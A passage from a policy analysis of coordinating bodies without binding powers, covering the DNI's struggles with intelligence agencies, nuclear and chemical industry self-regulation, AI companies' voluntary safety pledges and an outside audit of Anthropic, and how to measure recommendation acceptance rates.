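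Blair would have been better off leaving open whether the DNI could choose representatives. Before May 2009, a DNI could at least claim that power. After the ruling, a DNI no longer could, and every other agency had seen the CIA defy a directive and win.

### Waiting

The first three DNIs had all left by May 2010, five years after the office opened, and their deputies changed too. Michael Hayden, the first principal deputy, left after about a year to run the CIA, and John Negroponte, the first DNI, left little more than six months later. In *Intelligence Reform: A Glass Half Full* (2024), David Shedd, who was the office's chief of staff, calls their departures the office's first major setback.

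Large reforms can take most of a director's term. The 2008 revision of Executive Order 12333, the basic order on intelligence, took about 16 months to negotiate, and McConnell was in office for only 23. Turnover later got worse. Five people held the post between 2017 and 2021, three of them as acting directors.

There is little direct evidence that agencies deliberately delayed until the pressure for reform passed, but experience had taught their staff to expect reforms to fade. Neary counted 14 studies of the intelligence community in its first 60 years, most of which changed very little. A 1949 report found that one person could not run both the CIA and the wider community, but Congress did not separate the two jobs until 2004. After the 2008 election, senior intelligence officials advised the incoming administration to avoid grand plans because the community had "reform fatigue".

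### Shrinking the office

The DNI's office began with about 1,000 people from other parts of the intelligence community, and Congress authorised 500 more. By 2024 it had about 1,750, which Hayden and colleagues point out was less than 1 percent of the community's government workforce. Critics instead compared the office's size with the original plan. "The original idea was it would be very small," Steven Cash, a former CIA officer and Senate Intelligence Committee official, said in WXXI News' *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community* (2026).

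In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced ODNI 2.0, a plan to cut the workforce by nearly half, MeriTalk reported. More than 500 people had already left since she took office. The plan moved the work of three centres (for foreign influence operations, weapons proliferation and biological threats, and cyber threats) into other parts of the office. Senator Tom Cotton had proposed a cap of 650 staff, but the Senate Intelligence Committee replaced it with an order for Gabbard to determine within 90 days the maximum number of staff she needed.

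In June 2026 President Trump called the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) unnecessary or too big. Its acting director, Bill Pulte, removed roughly 50 people in less than a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Jay Clayton, who took over in August 2026, has reversed some of this. He ended one of Gabbard's declassification projects and halted plans for a firing range and a private dining room at headquarters, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, which drew on New York Times reporting. Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026) quotes a November NBC News report that he was asking some former staff to return. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) adds that he was focusing on staff lent by the agencies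 who had been sent home in the cuts.

The President and the office's own leaders ordered these cuts, so the cuts are not evidence of agency resistance. The agencies still benefited, because they got their staff back and faced a weaker overseer. The cuts also show how vulnerable an office is when it depends on borrowed staff. A director can return them to their agencies in a week, but the office needs the agencies' cooperation to get them back.

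Cuts that look administrative can affect important work. Several hundred of the office's positions were in the National Counterterrorism Center, which watches for terrorist threats around the clock. In the week before the attempted bombing of the Detroit flight, Blair and the centre's director were discussing how to divide a $30 million cut. Nobody has shown that this contributed to the failure to stop the bomber from boarding.

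### The agencies' case

Some of what looks like obstruction to the DNI's office is an agency head doing the job the law assigns. The NSA and the NGA have a formal duty to support combat operations. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, a secretary of defense who let an outside official reassign NSA or NGA staff would have answered for the consequences. Burgess (2024), in *Perspectives on Standing Up ODNI*, recalls that Donald Rumsfeld, who had opposed centralising intelligence, told his intelligence chief that the whole department would comply with the new law, and met him privately to check that it was complying. Clapper (2024), in *Reorganizations*, says Rumsfeld also had the intelligence chief's post created to match the DNI's weight, so he could comply without giving up influence to the DNI.

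The CIA had its own grievances. Morell recalls that part of the agency's budget went to the DNI every year, in many cases for work the CIA thought it was already doing well, such as terrorism analysis. He concedes that the CIA also opposed the new post because it was "at the top of the heap" and wanted to stay there. When he left government in 2013, he did not believe the DNI had made the CIA any better at collecting intelligence, analysing it or running covert operations, though he could not judge the effect on other agencies. He did come to see some benefits. The CIA's director could concentrate on the CIA, and the President heard disagreements from across the intelligence community, whereas one part of one agency had previously decided what he saw.

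Other insiders saw larger gains. Thomas Fingar and Mary Margaret Graham, the two former deputy directors who credited the office with opening up access to data, wrote that "feudal baronies" were becoming networks of people who saw themselves as part of one enterprise. Cash, who has criticised the Trump administration's changes, also names information sharing as the main advance since 2001. Even Neary thought the country was safer than before the reform, though he credited this mostly to a doubling of intelligence spending.

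The sharpest disagreement is over what the office is for. In July 2026, Clayton described to senators a "fairly lean" board of directors that would rely on reports from the agencies. The Cipher Brief also calls for the office to give up its operational functions. Neary disagreed, arguing that a DNI without operational oversight is just an extra layer of bureaucracy. The agencies would have less reason to resist Clayton's model, because the office wouldn't compete with them. But a board that relies on the agencies' own reports would struggle to notice relabelled posts, which look fine in those reports.

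### The arithmetic of approvals

Delay and dilution do not require bad faith. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, two American political scientists, explained why in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. They counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If each approval independently had a 95 percent chance, the chance of getting all 70 would be 0.95 to the power of 70, or about 3 percent.

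| Chance that each approver agrees | 10 approvals | 30 approvals | 70 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 35 percent | 4 percent | less than 0.1 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 21 percent | 3 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 74 percent | 49 percent |

If each approver has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree falls below one half at the fourteenth approval. At 99 percent, it falls below one half at the sixty-ninth. Halving the number of approvals from 70 to 35 at 95 percent raises the chance of full agreement only to about 17 percent, so a coordinator gains more from making each approver nearly certain to agree than from halving the number of approvals.

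Joint duty was a real example of such a chain. An agency had to offer a vacancy, an officer had to volunteer, the home agency had to nominate that officer, and the receiving agency had to choose the nominee over the others. Someone also had to arrange the security clearance and the funding. If each of these six steps worked 90 percent of the time, only 53 percent of the postings would go through.

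The calculation assumes that approvers decide independently, but approvers in one government watch each other and the President. Suppose that half the time the President clearly backs a proposal and each of the 70 approvers agrees with probability 99.9 percent, and that the rest of the time each agrees with probability 90.1 percent. The average approver still agrees 95 percent of the time, but the chance that all 70 agree rises from about 3 percent to about 47 percent, almost entirely because of the cases where the President backs the proposal.

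Agency officials resisted the revision of Executive Order 12333. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board persuaded George W. Bush that the revision mattered, and he called a meeting of the National Security Council and bluntly told its members that he wanted the order updated promptly. That one meeting made many approvals more likely, and according to Hayden and colleagues, the resistance then faded.

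The formula also treats a refusal as final, but a coordinator can ask again. If everyone who refuses is asked a second time and agrees with probability 95 percent, the chance of success with 70 approvals rises to about 84 percent. But a second request usually comes with a concession, as it did with Analysis 101. The formula therefore underestimates the chance that something gets approved, but is probably closer to the truth about the chance that the original proposal survives intact. Delay is a further problem, since 70 approvals in sequence, at a week each, take 16 months even if nobody objects.

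### Counter-measures and what they cost

The DNI could have prevented much of the relabelling by requiring a qualifying post to bring specific changes for the officer, such as a different employer and a different boss to write the performance review. The drawback is that agencies must give up good people for up to two years, and promotions slow down until there are enough places. In late 2008 senior administrators from the agencies found a way to reduce these problems. They met at a CIA conference centre, showed each other their lists of likely future leaders, and traded the ones who still needed an outside posting. Each agency had to reveal its best people to its rivals. Hayden and colleagues say the exchange worked, but the agencies have never repeated it.

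A coordinator can limit how far a reform is diluted by deciding beforehand on the smallest version worth having. If some agencies won't accept that version, the coordinator can run it with those that will. Analysis 101, for example, could have stayed a month long for the agencies willing to send people. This approach leaves some agencies out, probably including those that most need the reform.

When agencies withhold information, the best remedy is direct access to their systems rather than relying on their reports. This requires staff to build and monitor the connections, which makes the office bigger and draws it toward operations, and a single leak can then expose more secrets. A small office could instead pick a few reported figures each year and check them thoroughly, for instance by interviewing 50 officers with joint-duty credit about where they had worked. Agencies will then take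 the most care over the figures they expect the office to check.

Blair mistakenly issued the directive before he had the President's decision. A coordinator who expects an appeal should get the ruling first, in private, where a refusal does little damage. This means giving up some fights and using the President's attention sparingly. Visible access to the President also helps. Bush told McConnell to attend every morning's intelligence briefing in person, because others would "take note" of who was first in and last out of his office. The briefings took time McConnell also needed for managing the agencies, and either job can feel full-time.

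A coordinating body can sometimes overcome resistance by giving an opponent a post on its own staff. In 2007 lawyers for the DNI and the Pentagon were deadlocked over who could waive the joint-duty rule for defence staff, and the White House had told them to work it out themselves. Clapper, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, proposed taking a second post on the DNI's staff and granting the waivers with the DNI's authority. The two sides signed the agreement within 45 days. Some of the DNI's staff suspected that he would serve the Pentagon's interests, and the DNI had in effect given the waiver power to the department the rule was meant to bind. The arrangement also depended on trust among a few officials who had known each other for years, and by 2024 Clapper thought it was dormant. The Cipher Brief now proposes making the Pentagon's intelligence chief the deputy DNI as well.

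Agencies find it harder to wait out a director who stays for years. Clapper served as DNI for six and a half years. A fixed term would make long service more common, but it could also leave a new President with a DNI whom he did not choose and has no reason to back. Writing a reform into a standing rule is safer, though only partly effective. The joint-duty requirement has outlasted every director since 2007, but Hayden and colleagues think the CIA has gone back to running it largely in its own way.

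An office can guard against shrinking by refusing work that does not need a coordinator. Ronald Sanders, who designed the joint-duty programme, writes in Government Executive's *What should we do with the ODNI?* that the DNI's office became a convenient place to put "organizational orphans" that fitted nowhere else, and such additions are an easy target for cuts. An office can also hire more permanent staff and borrow fewer, but it then loses some of its contacts, because people on loan know whom to call at their home agency and take what they have learned back with them. Giving functions away also has a drawback, because an office that only coordinates has little to show a Congress that asks what it is paying for.

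## Getting private firms to comply without a regulator's powers

A company does not answer to the President, and its owners may never hear that it ignored a coordinating body's request. Companies also compete, so one that pays for extra safety can lose business to a rival that does not.

Suppose twenty companies run similar plants. A safety measure would cost one of them $30 million and cut the chance of a serious accident at its plant by one percentage point. An accident would cost the plant's owner $2 billion and each of the other nineteen $500 million, because frightened customers and legislators would blame the whole industry. On average, the measure would save the company that adopts it $20 million, which is $10 million less than it costs, and would save the other nineteen $95 million in total. Each company would do best if all the others adopted the measure and it did not.

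*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this kind of free riding and two related problems. In adverse selection, the worst firms join a voluntary scheme because membership improves their reputation. In moral hazard, firms join and then make little effort because nobody can see what they do. The CIA's relabelled joint-duty posts were an example of the same problem within government.

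In the example, something has to make skipping the measure at least $10 million more expensive. A backstop, a body or law with binding powers for when voluntary compliance fails, could threaten a fine. An insurer could raise the premium, customers could buy elsewhere, and other companies could embarrass the chief executive. But each first needs to know whether the company took the measure.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

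US operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, partly because they feared being ruined together. They also had a direct financial reason to worry about each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, when the damage from an accident exceeds the owner's insurance, the owners of the other large reactors have to contribute. Jack Devanney, a nuclear advocate and scathing critic of the federal regulator, calls this a "suicide pact".

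INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, according to the part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that INPO wrote about its own work. About a third of its technical staff are on loan for 18 to 24 months, mostly from the operators. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people for short visits in 2025.

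Its staff follow each plant's data continuously and send the managers a summary twice a quarter. About every two years, a team visits the plant and compares it with standards that often go beyond federal rules. The team watches the control room crew deal with simulated emergencies, rates the plant from 1 to 5, and gives the result to the company's chief executive in person.

If the company does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. Suspension matters because, in Devanney's view, a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Members of the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, have told INPO to give the insurer copies of its evaluation reports, which the insurer checks for problems that could affect whether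 it covers a plant.

The public never sees INPO's ratings. Members may not pass its reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, depends on publishing its findings. INPO can work in private because the few people who see its findings have the power to act on them.

If the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) learns that a plant has broken a federal rule, it tells the company to report the violation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). If the company does not, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

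Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book is the best-known study of INPO, judged that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox's summary, he gave much of the credit to the small number of companies involved, government regulation that limited competition between them, and the NRC, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish a company for cheating.

Later data also look good. The *Tenth National Report* describes a marked fall in unplanned and extended shutdowns over the past decade and fewer plants in the lower rating categories. According to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), MIT researchers estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's lobby group, credits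 twenty years of improvement to the utilities, the NRC and INPO together.

None of this shows how much INPO itself contributed, because every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979. INPO has also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant. INPO began special reviews of such leaks the following year.

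Safety is also unusually profitable in this industry. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An operator may therefore recoup the cost of following INPO's advice by avoiding shutdowns, which makes the advice much easier to accept.

Newcomers are now straining the arrangement. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News, 2026). Most of the startups have never run a reactor, so they have seen none of the savings and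 do not yet have much to lose from someone else's accident.

### The chemical industry's promise

The US chemical industry tried self-regulation without inspectors. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership.

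The motive was typical. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control. The association's founders had also set it up to protect members from harmful regulation, and it was still committed to that, whereas INPO stays out of lobbying to protect its credibility.

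Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but not results. For example, a company had to work on "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could choose the size of the reduction, and King and Lenox point out that using less office paper might have counted. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside had to check it. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often restricts how competitors may punish each other.

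King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care had worked, using the figures on individual plants' toxic releases that the Environmental Protection Agency had collected since 1987. Their data ran through 1996 and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were in the programme at any time, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and added up each plant's releases. They then estimated the releases one would expect from a plant of that size, in that line of business, in that year. A plant's score was the difference between the two:

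score = actual weighted releases − expected weighted releases

A positive score meant a plant was dirtier than similar plants. King and Lenox averaged each firm's plant scores, weighted by production, and tracked how the averages changed.

Firms with worse scores were more likely to join, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, to remove lasting differences between firms, the estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during the period, so this test had little data to draw on. They therefore concluded with some confidence that the programme had not sped up improvement, but were more cautious about saying that it had slowed it.

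After 1990, the rest of the industry began to improve faster, while members continued at their old pace. Members' emissions alone would have made the programme look successful, because the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. Non-members may have improved faster because the programme drew public attention to them.

The study measured only toxic releases, one of several things the codes covered, and its data are little help for studying rare accidents. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The model accounted for only a small part of the difference between firms that improved and firms that did not. But the study had a large group of comparable non-members, which studies of INPO lack, so it is probably the best single piece of evidence on self-regulation without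 penalties.

The industry later changed Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle (2002), an industry representative told the researchers that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King describes the work, cites a federal report that credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. King lists outside pressure, from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and impartial checks first among the features that successful programmes share.

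### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 to study which American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to do so if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Plants that had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment were also more likely to keep it, while those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to.

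The first two findings don't necessarily conflict, even though close watching is a kind of threat. A regulator that inspects every company regularly differs from an official who tells one company to sign a pledge or face a penalty. A company that signs to avoid a penalty has got what it wanted once it signs. The result may also arise partly because companies that make promises without being threatened are already more conscientious.

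*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that plants that committed to self-policing went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then inspected them less. These effects appeared only among plants with clean records. A regulator can therefore use a voluntary scheme to identify companies it can safely leave alone, but such a scheme is a poor way to reform companies with bad records.

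Camacho reports that the NRC intends to reduce inspections at power plants, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Nieh calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but if INPO works partly because companies fear the NRC, cutting the NRC's inspections could weaken INPO too. The NRC can probably safely cut some inspections of experienced operators, but very few of startups that have no record.

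### What AI companies did with their pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated images. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 indicators and scores all 16 companies on each, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two researchers scored the items separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the team settled the rest by discussion. The average company satisfied about 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple did worst with 13.

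| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association (6 companies) | 74 percent |
| Companies outside the forum (10) | 41 percent |
| First group to sign, July 2023 (7) | 69 percent |
| Second group to sign, September 2023 (8) | 45 percent |

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Model weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 percent in one place, but that cannot be right, since eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored more than two thirds.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US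 AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The highest score, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because half the companies did not make models that generate them and so passed automatically. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which also advertises them. Customers can evidently get companies to disclose information that helps sales, but few customers can judge how well a developer protects its model weights.

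The scores could be too low or too high. A company may protect its weights well without publishing how, since the details can help thieves. But the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company also did things that worked against the commitment. Some commitments, such as "protecting children", were too vague to score with much confidence. The scores describe 2024, and practices have changed since then.

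A more basic problem is that Wang and colleagues did not compare signatories with companies that refused to sign, or companies' scores before and after signing. They suspect that the first companies to sign scored higher because the commitments were closer to what they already did. If so, signing mostly showed which companies were already more careful, as Toffel and Short found with self-policing, and the pledge may have changed little.

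In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading developers made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company mainly promised to publish a framework covering which risks it would treat as intolerable and what it would do as its models approached them. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether the company follows it requires access to the company.

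### METR at Anthropic

The most detailed such check so far was an outside review of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewer was METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI speeding up AI research. Among other things, METR criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

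Later that year Anthropic gave METR much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. Anthropic gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

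They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR also reviewed the company's August risk report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

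Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made cuts, and state whether a finding depended on the removed evidence. It used this freedom to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

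Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would have exposed commercially sensitive information and shown rivals how to go faster, which would have increased the risk METR was worried about.

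This is a reasonable argument against publication, but it also suits the company's commercial interests. Anthropic itself decided what to cut, so the public cannot tell how much of that material was dangerous to share. Still, the exercise let outsiders see internal evidence, and they contradicted the company's own report on an important point. No pledge had produced either result. METR could do this only because Anthropic had invited it, and no other developer has to do the same.

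An inspection can be useful even if its report is secret, as INPO's are. The public sees none of INPO's reports, which makes them more secret than METR's, but an insurer reads them, and the NRC hears about any violation that a company fails to report. Whether Anthropic's cuts matter therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone outside the company who could act on the full evidence has seen it.

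### Which conditions AI meets

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical firms in the 1990s | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's failure hurts the others | Yes, through shared liability and public fear | Yes, through reputation | Probably, through public fear and new laws |
| Outsiders inspect the work | About every two years | No | Sometimes, by invitation |
| Someone who can penalize the firm sees the results | Insurer and regulator | No | Rarely |
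| Rivals can share what they learn | Mostly | Partly | Very little about what makes models better |
| Outsiders can measure results | Yes, for example by counting shutdowns | Yes, for toxic releases | Abilities fairly well, safety poorly |
| Safety pays for itself | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |

AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models) most resemble nuclear operators in that there are few of them and a disaster at one would hurt them all. A small group is easier to inspect, and each member bears more of the harm from a shared failure. But new companies can enter AI much more easily than nuclear power, where building a plant takes years and requires a federal licence. INPO is already having trouble with a few dozen nuclear startups.

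Competition is the hardest difference between the two industries to remove. Nuclear utilities mostly sold power in separate territories when they founded INPO, so an operator lost nothing by teaching another how to avoid a shutdown. AI developers sell to the same customers, and the information that would best explain their risks is often what their rivals most want. In the example of the twenty plants, a $10 million penalty was enough, but if skipping the measure also won the company $200 million of business from slower rivals, the penalty would have to be at least $210 million.

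A coordinating body could more easily find someone to read the full evidence. It could ask developers to let inspectors give that evidence to a few officials with security clearances. It could then publish only the conclusions and a list of what it had withheld. This would answer McCandlish's objection about helping rivals, as long as the officials kept the evidence secret. Insurers or large customers could also insist on seeing the inspectors' rating before they sign a contract, without seeing the evidence. A coordinator can encourage both without new powers, though a developer could still refuse. The signatories of the September 2026 White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors, and the value of that promise depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see, and who receives the report.

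Officials would still need a way to act on a bad report. Some jurisdictions now have binding AI laws that could serve as a backstop. Short and Toffel's findings suggest that such a backstop works best when officials routinely inspect every developer, including those that have signed no commitments, because the companies with the worst records are the least likely to keep their promises.

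## Judging whether the body has made a difference

The evaluation needs planning before the coordinating body begins its work, because an evaluator who starts late may find that nobody recorded how organisations behaved beforehand.

### An evaluator's procedure

For example, a US agency that hires someone with a security clearance from another agency should normally accept that clearance instead of investigating the person again. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees how well agencies do this, and an evaluator could examine whether its oversight has made a difference.

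1. State the conduct to be changed. "Improve cooperation on clearances" is too vague to fail. "Each agency accepts another agency's clearance within ten days or records a reason" names who must do what, and by when.
2. Record a baseline. The evaluator counts acceptances and delays before the body acts, and checks a sample against personnel files. In a July letter to the DNI's office, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), the auditors reported that over 60 percent of the selected data the office used to oversee clearances in fiscal year 2024 was not reliable enough. A trend in such data may only reflect changes in record-keeping.
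3. Separate activity, compliance and results. Issuing a policy and holding meetings are activity. Agencies comply when they follow the policy. The result is that people start work sooner, without more clearances going to the wrong people.
4. Ask what would have happened anyway.

The fourth step is the hardest. Suppose that six of twelve agencies adopt the new procedure in its first year, and their average delay falls from 60 days to 40. In the other six, the delay falls from 60 days to 50, perhaps because every agency bought faster software. The procedure then accounts for about 10 days of the reduction, not 20. This estimate assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, but the keenest agencies may have volunteered first. A coordinator that cannot serve every agency at once can avoid this problem simply by drawing lots for the order in which they join.

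If every organisation joined a coordinating body at the same time, an evaluator can look for a period when the body stopped operating. The Pentagon council where components discuss the responsible use of AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, four of the ten components that GAO surveyed said that during the gap they had run into problems that joint input could have eased. This is better evidence than a list of the council's meetings, but it is still weak, because people tend to agree when an auditor asks whether more help would have been useful.

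### What acceptance rates count

Most bodies that make recommendations report an acceptance rate, the share of them that recipients carry out to the body's satisfaction. GAO's rate was 78 percent in fiscal year 2026, just short of its 80 percent target, according to its *Performance*.

GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* explains that each year's rate covers the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, so the 78 percent describes those of fiscal year 2021. GAO's staff must confirm that the agency has acted, for example from documents or interviews, and a senior executive reviews their finding. Partly implemented recommendations do not count toward the rate.

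Until 2025 GAO gave agencies four years to implement its recommendations before calculating the implementation rate, and then it switched to five. The rise from 70 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025 reflects this longer wait rather than better compliance, since both figures describe recommendations from fiscal year 2020. GAO disclosed the change and reasonably explained that agencies keep working on recommendations during the fifth year.

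Counting partial action can also raise the measured success rate. In its work on duplicated federal programmes, GAO reports that Congress and the agencies have "fully or partially" addressed 77 percent of 2,148 matters and recommendations. They have fully addressed 72 percent, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*.

In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and closed 9 as unacceptable, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. Of the 76 closed in those two categories, 88 percent were acceptable. Dividing 67 by 131 would not give a valid acceptance rate, because the Board counts a new recommendation once however many recipients it has, but counts a closed one separately for each recipient.

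| | GAO | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| What the rate covers | All recommendations from five years earlier | Recommendations closed during the year |
| A recommendation that is still open | Counts as a failure | Does not count |
| Partial or different action | Partial action counts as a failure | The Board can accept an alternative that meets the aim |
| Who checks | GAO staff, using documents and interviews | The Board, largely from the recipient's reply |
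| Latest rate | 78 percent (fiscal year 2026) | 88 percent (2025, worked out from its totals) |

The NTSB usually takes several years to close a recommendation, and a recipient that stalls throughout that time does not lower the NTSB's rate. The agencies that receive GAO's recommendations therefore did not necessarily do worse than the NTSB's recipients.

An older official series, NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), rises from 80.5 percent in 1988 to 82.2 percent in 2008 and never changes by more than 0.4 points in a year. A rate this steady is probably cumulative, counting every recommendation closed to date. If the Board had already closed 10,000 recommendations and recipients then refused half of the next 100, a cumulative rate of 82 percent would fall by only about a third of a point.

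Averages also don't show which recipients have the worst records. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined the 1,396 recommendations that the Board had made to the Federal Aviation Administration since 2000. The Board had closed nearly a quarter as unacceptable or replaced them after another crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (Trains, 2026) describes a journalism centre's analysis in which the railway regulator did much worse, having acted on 5 of 81 recommendations. How bad that record is depends on how long the 81 had been waiting.

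### When the important recommendations fail

Acceptance rates count a recommendation to add a line to a manual the same as one to create a national safety system, so they can be a misleading measure of whether the body has made a difference.

Body A and Body B each make 100 recommendations. In each set, 20 recommendations would bring 80 percent of the total benefit. Body A's recipients accept 80 recommendations, but only 4 of the important 20. Body B's recipients accept only 40, but these include 16 of the important 20.

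A weighted score measures the share of the possible benefit that recipients have accepted:

weighted score = benefit of accepted recommendations ÷ benefit of all recommendations

If the total benefit is 100 points, each important recommendation is worth 4 points and each of the other eighty is worth a quarter of a point.

| | Important ones accepted (of 20) | Others accepted (of 80) | Acceptance rate | Weighted score |
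|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body A | 4, worth 16 points | 76, worth 19 points | 80 percent | 35 percent |
| Body B | 16, worth 64 points | 24, worth 6 points | 40 percent | 70 percent |

Body A has twice the acceptance rate and half the weighted score.

Nobody knows real benefits this precisely, but an evaluator only has to judge whether the twenty important recommendations account for more than 52 percent of the benefit. If they do, Body B does better.

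Real benefits can be at least as concentrated. GAO (2026) identified 24 recommendations that could each bring $1 billion or more. One, that Congress should have Medicare pay hospital outpatient departments and doctors' offices the same for certain services, could save $156.9 billion over ten years. GAO's estimate for all its open recommendations together, made with a different method, was $132 billion to $251 billion. Most open recommendations have no individual estimate, often because the data do not exist, so evaluators have to assign many of the weights by judgement.

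That person should not work for the body and should finish before any replies arrive. Otherwise it is tempting to rate the rejected recommendations as less important. Even honest reclassification makes the record harder to interpret. GAO's list of priority recommendations for the DNI's office fell from 14 in May 2025 to 6 by July 2026. The office had implemented one of the original 14, while GAO had taken eight others off the list and added a new one.

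### Europe's yearly recommendations

The European Union has issued economic recommendations to its member states every year since 2011, in a cycle called the European Semester. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes them, and the Council of national ministers adopts them. The Council has to explain any departure from the Commission's text, as the European Trade Union Confederation noted when ministers adopted the 2026 recommendations (ETUC, 2026).

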